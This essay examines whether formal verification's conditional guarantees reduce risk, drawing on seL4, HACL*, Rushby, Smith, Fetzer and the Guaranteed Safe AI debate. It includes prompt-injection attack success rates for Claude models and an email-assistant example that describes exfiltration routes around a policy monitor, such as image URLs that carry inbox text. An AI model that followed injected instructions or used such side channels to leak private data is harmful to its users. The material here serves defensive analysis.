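# Whether formal guarantees reduce risk by concentrating uncertainty in fewer, more checkable assumptions

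## What a conditional guarantee is and what it leaves to evidence

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. It requires a model and a specification, both written in a formal language. The model describes the system and whatever can happen to it, and the specification states what the system is supposed to do or must never do. The proof shows that the specification holds in every case the model allows. A program called a proof checker usually checks the proof and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of logic, so it matters little who wrote it. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) left most of the proofs about a Microsoft cryptographic library to AI agents in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. They did not have to trust the agents, because the proof checker Lean checked everything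 the agents produced.

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a property if a stated set of premises holds. A premise (or assumption) is a statement about the system or the world that the proof uses but does not establish. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes the result of a proof in similar terms, as certain properties that hold in a certain model, provided certain assumptions are true. Because the proof is about the model, the guarantee depends on the real machine behaving like the model, which the proof does not show.

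Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relationship as a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". $m$ stands for the model, $x$ for the data used to build it, $w$ for the real system, $e$ for the conditions that system meets in operation, and $u$ for all four together. $\hat{G}$ is the property proved of the model, $G$ is the property people want in the world, and $A$ is the set of assumptions. A proof checker can settle whether $\hat{G}$ holds. The assumptions in $A$ concern the fit between model and world, so people have to check them against evidence. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it is falsifiable, so they exclude statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

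### Proof and test

A small function that Ho and colleagues simplified from the ML-KEM encryption standard shows what a theorem does and does not cover. The function finds the remainder of a number $x$ after division by 3,329 without dividing. It multiplies $x$ by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product, multiplies what remains by 3,329 and subtracts the result from $x$. The theorem is that for every $x$ below 6,658, this procedure finishes without an error and gives the right remainder.

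The limit on $x$ is a small example of a premise. Any verified function that relies on this theorem must come with a proof that the number it passes in is small enough. Such premises therefore carry over from each function to its callers until they reach unverified software, which Ho and colleagues trust to respect the limits.

A tester could run all 6,658 inputs in a moment and learn just as much about this function. Proof is worth the effort when there are too many cases to test them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, and an email can contain any text.

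A test result covers only the cases someone tried, and extending it to other cases also requires an assumption. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) discuss fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs to provoke faults. Fuzzing gives assurance if the program in use never reaches a state that it did not reach during fuzzing. They think this is almost certainly false for any program of realistic size, though they admit to relying on intuition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The record supports a low failure rate on similar roads, but it stops being good evidence if human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars.

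Tests of AI systems against attack are similar. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, to make the system follow them. The instructions may be in a website or a database, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, which neither the user nor the developer controls. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the AI company Anthropic found that attacks on its Claude Opus 5 model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the rate was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts.

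These are very good results, but they come from a sample. If the 129 scenarios had been a random draw from the attacks the model will meet, zero successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 2.3 percent. Attackers also repeat what works instead of choosing attacks at random. The success rate also depends on the setting and the number of tries. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) concludes more generally that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds.

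### An imaginary email assistant

Suppose an assistant reads a user's mail, summarises it, and writes and sends replies. Above all, the user wants the assistant never to send private data to an unapproved address, no matter what an incoming message contains.

A language model reads data and writes drafts, but it cannot send anything itself and can only pass a draft and an address to a small conventional program, the enforcing program. Each item of data is labeled private or public when it arrives, and any draft the model writes after reading private data counts as private. A written policy lists the addresses to which private data may go. The enforcing program sends a draft if the draft is public or the address is on the list, and otherwise discards it.

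The proof is by induction on the number of steps the assistant has taken. Let $S_n$ be the set of pairs $(d, a)$ such that the assistant has sent data $d$ to address $a$ within its first $n$ steps. The claim is that for every $n$ and every pair in $S_n$, if $d$ is labeled "private", then $a$ is on the list. At the start the assistant has sent nothing, so $S_0$ is empty and the claim holds. At each later step, the enforcing program adds at most one pair, and only after checking that $d$ is not labeled "private" or that $a$ is on the list. So if the claim holds for $S_n$, it also holds for $S_{n+1}$, and by induction it holds for every $n$.

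This argument does not depend on how the language model reacts to a message, so it covers prompt injections that nobody has invented yet and would cover a language model that an attacker had taken over completely. Designs for real agents are meant to have the same independence. For example, the policy checks in *APPA* (2026) hold regardless of what the language model does.

The argument is short because it leaves so much to its premises:

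1. The enforcing program runs as modelled.
2. The written policy matches what the user wants.
3. Incoming data carries the right labels.
4. No other channel leads out.

The premises are needed at different points. The induction holds only if the enforcing program checks every pair before sending it, which is the premise that the program runs as modelled, and if nothing else can send, which is the premise about other channels. The premises about the policy and the labels are needed to interpret the conclusion, because the theorem is about a label and a list, while the user cares about secrets and people. If a tax return arrives labelled "public", the assistant may send it to a stranger, and the theorem will still be true.

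Published theorems about such agents come with similar lists. Dongol states seven assumptions for proofs about agents that read untrusted mail. One is that the language model reaches its tools only through a monitoring program, and another is that the attacker cannot write to the sources the agent trusts.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that the enforcing program runs as modelled is often another proof, this time about the program's code. People have to check whatever that proof doesn't cover by review and measurement. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), have proved that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. People review the low-level code by hand, and they can compare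 the hardware model with the chip. Murray and van Oorschot describe a formal model of ARM's instructions whose makers checked it extensively against real processors.

No experiment on the program can show that the policy matches what the user wants. That evidence has to come from the user, who might go through concrete cases, such as whether the assistant may send a payslip to the accountant and whether it still may after the user changes accountants. The task is easier when a published document sets out what people want, but a user's wishes come with no such document. Ho and colleagues write their specifications line by line alongside the official cryptographic standard, have experts review the match, and run the standard's own test cases. They also prove facts that should follow if the specification is right, such as that decryption undoes encryption. The proof checker does not catch a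 wrong specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, points out that a misstated theorem passes the check and establishes nothing.

People can check the labels in a more ordinary way, by labeling a few thousand past messages by hand and counting how often the automatic labels disagree. The evidence for this premise of the proof is therefore a test on a sample, with the limits that samples have. Supporting the premise also requires finding out who can influence the labels. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. It may look like the user's own data, but an attacker can write in it, so it does not qualify as a trusted source.

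The evidence for the premise that no other channel leads out is a thorough search that finds none. Engineers can list every way the machine communicates, block what the assistant does not need, watch the network traffic, and pay skilled attackers to try. The search has to include unusual routes. One of Dongol's assumptions is that showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can see, such as loading an image. To display an image from the web, a mail program requests it from a server by its address, and that address can contain text copied from the inbox. Whoever runs the server then has the text, even though the assistant has sent no mail. Information can also leak through the time a computation takes. Ho and colleagues leave these timing leaks out of their proofs, and the library's developers test the compiled program for them.

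### Five kinds of premise

Premises about ordinary software are the easiest to remove, because a further proof can turn them into theorems. The seL4 developers say they once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. They say they could in theory eliminate every assumption on their list, but that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

Physical devices make up that layer. A proof about a program's memory normally assumes that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, the attacker accesses some cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change. The proof is still valid, as Murray and van Oorschot stress, because it is about a model in which cells change only when written to.

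Whoever runs the system controls its configuration and can make a premise true or false by changing a setting. The proofs that programs on seL4 cannot leak information to one another require the operator to switch off the delivery of device interrupts, the signals hardware sends when it needs a response, but many operators need interrupts. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a design that relies on seL4 to isolate its parts, and acknowledges in its table of trust assumptions that the deployed version is not the fully verified one.

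A formal guarantee can depend on assumptions about what people intend. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, includes a theorem about the integrity of the agent's actions. The theorem assumes that a user who accepts a proposed action intends exactly that action. This assumption is false when a user clicks "accept" out of habit, and no property of the software can prevent that.

Of the things a security proof makes assumptions about, attackers are the least controllable. The proof has to fix what the attacker can see and do, but a real attacker may not stay within those limits. Murray and van Oorschot discuss proofs that one process on an ARM chip cannot learn another's data. The proofs assume an attacker who can observe registers and memory but cannot measure time. Murray and van Oorschot separate assumptions about attackers from other assumptions partly because people struggling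 to prove a theorem may be tempted to make it easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

A single listed assumption can combine several kinds. For example, "The enforcing program runs as modelled" is an assumption about the software, the chip it runs on and how somebody installed it. Authors also write down some kinds more often than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and robots). Of the tags they assigned, 53.8 percent concerned the model itself and 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions about human behaviour and about faults or tampering were rarer still, but the survey excluded research on security and on human interaction with these machines, which would probably contain more of them.

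### The question in dispute

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, separates two doubts about any argument that a system is safe: doubt about the reasoning and doubt about what people know of the system and its surroundings. Proof checkers can nearly eliminate the first. The second is a matter of evidence, and every guarantee rests partly on that evidence. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, insist that whether a real system meets a set of assumptions is an empirical question that no proof can settle. They also write that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions".

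Defenders and critics of formal guarantees disagree about whether that concentration reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty of a statement here means the probability that it is false, and the statement in question is that the email assistant will never send private data to an unapproved address. Defenders hold that organizing the evidence around a few assumptions, such as the four premises, makes this probability smaller than it would be after testing the assistant as a whole. Critics hold that the same uncertainty has moved into the premises, and that the total may be as large as before.

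## The case that explicit premises reduce risk

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defends a family of designs that check an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a model of the world. Ammann agrees with critics that no such model is perfect, but replies that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed approaches do not obviously need more of these beliefs or more contentious ones. Ammann argues that guaranteed approaches differ from others because they make their assumptions explicit and use models that people can audit.

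Most premises on a guarantee's list are risks that a tested system runs too, and writing them down does not add to them. A faulty chip can falsify the premise that the email assistant's enforcing program runs as modelled, but it can also ruin an assistant that has passed ten thousand tests. A forgotten second channel leaks data from either assistant. The developers of seL4 say that their proofs do not cover cosmic rays that change the contents of memory, and that traditional tests don't help against them either.

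Writing premises down doesn't remove them. Ammann's reply shows at most that a guarantee starts out no worse than the alternatives. Defenders of guarantees still have to explain why a system whose premises are written down should fail less often.

### Reasoning and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, turns the distinction between reasoning and knowledge into a procedure for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Evidence supports the lowest claims in the argument, such as the claim that incoming mail carries the right labels. People judge those claims by probability and accept each one as a premise once the evidence for it passes a threshold. Every step above these premises must be deductive, meaning that the lower claims strictly imply the higher ones. As a result, Rushby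 writes, "all uncertainty is located in the assessment of evidence".

Rushby rules out looser reasoning because nobody can tell how loose it is. Suppose an argument contains a step of this form:

$$p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n \ \text{ suggests } \ c$$

Unless the step is a plain fallacy, some missing statement $a$ would make it deductive:

$$a \wedge p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n \ \Rightarrow \ c$$

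The doubt in the original step is then doubt about $a$. Anyone who knew something about $a$ ought to have put it in the argument, so nobody can estimate the doubt while $a$ is missing. For example, someone might argue that private data is probably safe because the assistant's enforcing program runs as modelled and the policy and labels are right. This argument leaves out the premise that data can't get out through any other channel. Nobody can estimate how likely "probably" is until someone states that premise, and engineers can then look for other channels.

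Deductive steps also make large arguments easier to review. Rushby notes that nobody can take in a whole assurance case at once. If the steps are deductive, a reviewer can check them one at a time, asking whether the lower claims imply the higher one and whether each claim means the same thing wherever it appears. If a step has a gap, the reviewer has to hope that something elsewhere in the case makes up for it.

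For the evidence itself, Rushby recommends asking how well it discriminates between a true claim and a false one. One measure compares the probability of the evidence $E$ if the claim $C$ is true with its probability if $C$ is false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

In Rushby's small model of software testing, a correct system passes its tests 98.53 percent of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07 percent of the time, so a correct system is only about three times as likely to pass. Much of the trouble comes from the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. Rushby then requires reviewers to be confident that the specification is testable before testing begins. The pass rates become 99.45 and 13.33 percent, and the ratio rises to about seven and a half. The gain comes from checking an assumption that had been implicit in the tests. Rushby admits that the probabilities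 are "plucked from the air", so the example shows how such a gain can arise but not how large it usually is.

Rushby also concedes that strictly deductive arguments may be hard to build, and guesses that they suit claims about software correctness better than claims about the safety of a whole system. Locating uncertainty in the evidence reduces it only if the proof has ruled out some ways of failing, or if people go on to collect better evidence than they otherwise would have, and defenders claim that both happen.

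### Inputs that no test would reach

Cryptographic programs work with numbers hundreds of digits long. They store each number in pieces and carry from one piece to the next, as in addition on paper. For ten years OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, contained a squaring routine that mishandled a carry for a tiny share of inputs. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* (Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne, 2025) gives the probability of triggering the bug as $2^{-64}$ on 32-bit processors and $2^{-128}$ on 64-bit ones. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second on a 32-bit machine would wait about 585 years, on average, for the first failure. Nobody could have completed a proof that the routine squares every number correctly, because it squared some numbers incorrectly.

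Attackers can often choose what they send to a cryptographic program, so even an error this rare can matter, though it would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random. Steinbach and colleagues stress that a bug can be rare in normal operation and still highly exploitable. Attackers can also choose what they send to the email assistant, since anyone can write to it.

Proofs do not catch every bug of this sort. Steinbach and colleagues collected 53 hard-to-find bugs from open-source cryptographic projects. A proof of correct output rules out the arithmetic mistakes among them but does not address the timing leaks. Such a proof can also miss bad random numbers. Sony's signing code for the PlayStation 3 reused a number that should have been fresh and unpredictable for each signature, and hackers worked out Sony's private key from the published signatures. The signatures were all valid, so a proof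 that the code produces valid signatures would have succeeded, with the quality of the random numbers left as a premise.

### Knowing where to look

Once a proof covers part of a system, reviewers can spend their time on the rest. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who explained in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation" and leaves attackers and analysts with the remaining parts. The developers of seL4 therefore deny that their assumptions are limitations. They argue that, with an exhaustive list of assumptions, people need to establish trust in only a few small, specific pieces rather than many thousands of lines of code.

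A proof's stated limits can show where a system may still fail, as they did for the seL4 kernel. In 2012 researchers finished a proof that seL4 stops information from flowing between programs it is supposed to keep apart. They warned in their paper that the proof did not exclude leaks through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads, such as an extra register that someone forgets to clear when moving the kernel to a new chip. Within a month of this warning, as Murray and van Oorschot recount, Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind on the processor for which they had verified the kernel. seL4 failed to clear a piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could use it to signal to another. The timing doesn't prove that the warning led Lyons to the leak. The team then used further proofs, on a detailed model of the ARM processor, to search for similar leaks.

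Proof tools can also show reviewers what each premise supports. Rushby suggests temporarily removing an assumption and seeing how the proof fails. Reviewers can use the results to decide which premises deserve the most effort.

The premises may also be simpler than a full description of the system. An engineer's simulation of a car's brakes computes the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but a safety argument may need only the maximum stopping distance. Rushby expects doubts about such a limit to be easier to settle than doubts about all the simulation's equations.

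People can keep checking a stated premise after the system is in use. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup system when the two diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, replied below the post that such monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one depends on premises that may prove false, and the monitor checks them. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that the programme had produced no demonstration. Another commenter thought the criticism unfair because the founding paper was less than a year old, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

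### The record of HACL*

The best-documented attempt to show that formal guarantees concentrate uncertainty in practice comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers write the algorithms in a dialect of F*, a language for programs and proofs about them, and their tools translate the verified source into C. Some algorithms also have verified assembly versions. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes what has gone wrong in nine years of use.

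The library has 245,000 lines of verified F* source, which produce 135,000 lines of lower-level code. Another 1,800 lines are unverified C stubs, supporting code that handles such things as differences between platforms. The developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. Bugs in the stubs were more common. Some concerned the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number, and users found them when they ran the library on platforms that the developers' automatic tests did not cover.

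The bugs clustered in the stubs, which make up about 1.3 percent of the lower-level code. Steinbach and colleagues cite an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. At that rate, 135,000 lines would contain roughly 135 to 3,375 errors.

Defenders would predict this pattern, but it does not show how much the proofs contributed to it. The industry average covers all kinds of software, most of it written with less care than a cryptographic library. A fair comparison would need an unverified library of similar size, age and purpose, with equally skilled developers and as many outside reviewers, and Bhargavan offers none. Bhargavan also gives no total number of bugs and, as one of the library's developers, is not an independent source for where they occurred. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, disputes a similar account of libcrux, a newer library that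 Bhargavan's team maintains.

Nine years without a reported arithmetic error are also weak evidence against very rare errors. OpenSSL's users went ten years without noticing the mishandled carry, and users of HACL* could have missed one just as easily. The proof is the reason to believe that the library's arithmetic has no such error. The years of use are better evidence about the premises, and that evidence is mixed. People found and fixed the faults in the stubs, as defenders would hope. But the two specification errors meant that the developers had proved the wrong thing, and the size of the verified code gave no protection against that.

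### One check for many systems

Checking a premise is more useful when several systems share it. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen built an ARM model and tested it against real processors. Murray and van Oorschot describe two teams that later relied on it, one to prove that processes on an ARM chip cannot read each other's data and the other to look for further leaks in seL4. Neither team had to repeat the original tests. Ammann hopes that AI developers could similarly reuse a world model and a safety specification from one AI model to the next. That would make safety work cheaper and give companies less reason to skip it. Test results are harder to reuse, because a new model may fail where the old one succeeded.

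Anyone who reuses a processor model in a new proof still has to judge whether it is accurate in the respects that matter to that proof. For example, ARM's manual leaves certain results undefined and calls them "unknown", and they can differ from one moment to the next. Fox and Myreen's model represents every unknown result by a single fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot think this is probably harmless for proofs about isolation, but someone could use the same model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown result, which is false of real chips. Checking the model for each new proof is much less work than retesting processors, though a mistake in a shared model can affect every proof built on it.

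### Inspection by outsiders

When premises are listed in writing, each can go to the people best placed to judge it. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example in a comment on Ammann's post of a machine that makes DNA to order and accepts only sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board might draw up the list without needing to read the machine's code. The engineers would then have to ensure only that the machine makes nothing else, which they could do without knowing which sequences are dangerous.

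Ammann sees a use for this among parties who distrust each other. If several companies or governments agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and they can state that limit formally, each can check a proof that the others have complied. Some cryptographic methods allow this without revealing the underlying data. If the parties relied on test results instead, they would have to trust the testers or share commercially sensitive information.

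The inspectors also have to know that the proof applies to the machine they are inspecting. Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann answers, doubts that anyone can establish this, because the real circuits might contain defects or back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, which adds another premise to the list.

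### Shrinking the assumptions

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich supports this kind of work but rejects its most ambitious claim. He was responding to *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post by David Manheim. Manheim imagines a car in which a neural network drives but simpler, verified code blocks any action that would break formal rules for not causing accidents. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the sensors fail at their measured rates and that other road users obey the law.

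Dietterich concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A proof would require the car to measure its uncertainty perfectly, even about things nobody has seen on a road before, and Dietterich considers that impossible. For example, manufacturers keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move in ways that are hard to predict.

Dietterich therefore proposed renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions very explicitly and measure progress by how far they could shrink them. Manheim added the phrase to the post's title and edited the text to spell out more conditions, such as no pedestrian jumping into the road away from a crossing and no lightning striking the car.

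These additions made the list longer and the post more accurate, so the number of items is a poor measure of progress. An author can also shorten a list by folding three premises into one sentence. A better test is whether the proof now needs less to be true. If a new assumption $A'$ replaces an old one $A$, and $A$ implies $A'$, then $A'$ holds whenever $A$ did and perhaps in other cases too:

$$A \Rightarrow A' \quad\text{gives}\quad P(\neg A') \le P(\neg A)$$

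seL4 has made progress of this kind. Without a further check, a guarantee about the running kernel needs the premise that the compiler and linker, the programs that turn source code into machine code, translated the kernel correctly. On some processors an automatic tool now verifies their output. The guarantee there needs only the weaker premise that if they had made a mistake, the tool would have caught it. For this premise to be false, the translation has to be wrong and the tool has to miss the error. The developers acknowledge that two of the programs involved in this check give less assurance than their main proof assistant. Even so, the new premise is at least as likely to be true as the old one.

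Assumptions can grow again after launch. Dietterich, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk. New kinds of events are one cause, but he thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains the system.

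## The case that the risk only moves

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that an AI system is safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this does not solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Anyone who relies on the proof still has to find out whether the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on direct threat modelling, listing what worries them and asking why each thing would or would not happen.

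Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool used by about a million developers that can also verify some Python programs. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and describes a substantial gap between each and the next. For the email assistant, the property is that secrets stay private, the specification is the rule about labels and addresses, the implementation is the program that enforces the rule, and reality includes a mail program that loads images.

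The inductive proof connects the specification to a model of the implementation. A threat modeller could skip it and start with the mislabeled tax return and the image request that carries text out of the inbox. If the enforcing program is only a few lines long, the proof confirms something few people doubted.

### The rising moon

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is decades old. On October 5, 1960, an American radar station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways and notes that the radars had met every specification. The people assessing the threat did not believe the alarm, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

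Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the alarm. Smith's argument that it would not has five steps:

1. Programmers have to describe the world to a computer by means of a model, and every model ignores most of what is there. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles.
2. The computer's actions take effect in the whole world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
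3. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model.
4. The proof therefore shows nothing about how well the model fits the world, and nobody has a theory of that fit.
5. Systems commonly fail because the model fits badly, so a system can fail even though someone has proved its program correct.

Every conditional guarantee depends on the fit in the fourth step, the bridge premise that the formal model matches the real system in every respect that matters. That premise was false in 1960. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too.

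Smith also doubts that people can write down what they want. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is a given number. A program proven to meet it may return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Household objects are even harder to specify. A buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, volume and power use, but would also expect it not to fling projectiles when the door opens. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete.

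Smith therefore wants computer scientists to call the result of a proof "relative consistency" rather than correctness, because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Much of this also applies to testing, since a simulation is built on a model and cannot reveal that the model is wrong. Engineers who tested the radar on simulated missiles would also have failed to anticipate the moon. Smith trusts experience with the system in its real setting, but nobody could safely get that experience for a defence against nuclear attack. Smith also grants that attempting a proof makes programmers state their model explicitly and often uncovers bugs, which is part of what defenders of formal guarantees claim.

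### Fetzer's argument from physical causes

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). According to Fetzer, a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports a three-step summary of the argument:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance mathematically.
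2. This is possible for algorithms, which are abstract and which no machine can execute, but not for programs that a machine can execute.
3. People therefore gain little, and may lose much, by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

Fetzer supports the second step by pointing out that a running computer is a complex system of physical causes. People learn about physical causes from experience, which never gives the certainty of a mathematical proof.

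Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided that its first step describes what proponents of verification believe, but many of them denied believing it. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten computer scientists accused Fetzer of wrongly supposing that verification is meant to provide an absolute guarantee. William Bevier and two colleagues wrote that verification aims to make highly accurate predictions about running programs. They added that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters.

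Fetzer had some reason for the first step. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had called programming an exact science, in which pure deduction could in principle reveal every consequence of running a program. But Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment". Barwise left them out when he quoted it, and a reader restored them. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the debate, also quotes Hoare as saying that the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in a fully verified system. Hoare was describing a conditional guarantee, which Fetzer's argument does not undermine.

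Fetzer shows that some uncertainty always remains, but not how much. Barwise thinks the amount depends on what people are modelling. Engineers build computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are unusually good. Models of a program's surroundings and users are much worse, because users have beliefs, desires and physical limits. Barwise writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user. A proof therefore leaves little doubt if the theorem is about a computer's output, but a lot if it is about what people will do with that output.

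### Guarantees about physical systems

Andrew Dickson applied the argument to AI in 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson as saying that any guarantees will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but nobody proved anything about the physical landing, which a defective transistor could still have ruined.

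Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data such proofs would need. To predict what a machine will do to its surroundings, a prover needs to know their initial state. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect a person, for example, would take a simulation of the whole body.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about proposals for machines that synthesize only DNA they can prove harmless. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered that a biosafety board might draw up a list of approved sequences. This openly moves the hard question of which sequences are harmless from the machine to the board, which reduces risk if the board judges sequences better than the machine's users do.

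### Three claims in one phrase

The objection "you've just moved it around" can mean that the uncertainty is unchanged, that it falls by too little to justify the resources the proof requires, or that it grows because people become less careful. Let $r_0$ be the probability that a system fails without a proof and $r_1$ the probability that it fails with one.

The claim that the uncertainty is unchanged means that $r_1 = r_0$. With everything else equal, this is true only if the failures that the proof rules out would never have happened. Dickson's own figures for Mars missions contradict it. About half of these missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes some 20 percent of the failure risk to software. If verification removed all of the software risk, a mission with a 50 percent chance of failing would have a 40 percent chance instead. Most of the risk would remain, but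 some would have been removed rather than just moved. The claim is closer to the truth for a very simple program, such as a short enforcing program that any competent engineer would have written correctly.

The claim that the effort would be better spent elsewhere needs a third quantity, $r_t$, the probability of failure if the people doing the verification had worked on something else, such as threat modelling. The claim is then $r_t < r_1 < r_0$, meaning that verification reduces risk but the alternative reduces it more. This is the most charitable reading of Hatfield-Dodds, who sees formal verification as an important part of a portfolio of methods. Ammann also wants a portfolio, and argues only that guaranteed approaches deserve serious investment. The two therefore disagree about how much to invest in verification, and neither estimates $r_t$. Hatfield-Dodds also objects on commercial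 grounds that conventional software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers will go on using systems that nobody can verify.

The last claim is that $r_1 > r_0$. A proof does not make a machine worse, so the increase would have to come from what people do. Smith calls a proof "at best added insurance" and says it cannot replace real experience. Managers who cancel field trials because they have a proof may cancel the one that would have exposed a false premise.

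Smith also argues that wanting a proof can make a design more dangerous. Human behaviour is very hard to specify, so designers who want a provable system have a reason to leave people out of it. But in 1960 it was people who recognised the false alarm. Neither argument shows how often proofs make people careless, because that would take evidence about behaviour.

### Models that are loose on purpose

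Ammann replies to the critics that a model can be inexact and still be true. Ammann wants a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show and may also allow many that it never shows.

Let $W$ be the set of behaviours the real system can show, $M$ the set the model allows, and $S$ the set of safe behaviours. Then:

$$W \subseteq M \;\wedge\; M \subseteq S \;\Rightarrow\; W \subseteq S$$

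A proof can show that $M$ lies inside $S$, because both are mathematical objects. The model is sound if $W$ lies inside $M$. This condition replaces the bridge premise and is much weaker than requiring an exact match.

Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50. Suppose the equipment is safe below 80. The model allows any temperature below 50, and even an instant jump from 20 to 49 that no real device could make. All of these temperatures are below 80, so the equipment is safe if the model is sound. The engineers do not need to know the starting temperature or how heat flows through the casing, which makes Dickson's objection about starting data much weaker.

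Ammann treats viruses the same way. Predicting how many times an infected person will cough would require measurements that no one can make. Ammann suggests that scientists could instead guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to confirm that no pair would let the virus in. The check is conservative, so it would also forbid some helpful gene therapies.

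The guarantee can also be a probability, for example that a temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding a limit. Dickson complained that advocates promise failure rates of zero and said rough estimates would be a much more reasonable goal. A proved bound on a probability lies between zero failure rates and rough estimates, since it is exact about the model and allows for chance in the world.

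### How loose a model can be

Soundness is an empirical premise. A year of readings below 50 supports Ammann's model, but a stuck heater could take the temperature to 90 the next day. Engineers can add the heater and its safety switch to the model and prove that the switch cuts the power in time, but then they need a premise about the switch. Likewise, the check on viruses is sound only if no virus can get into a cell through several of its proteins acting together, and biologists would have to find out whether that is true.

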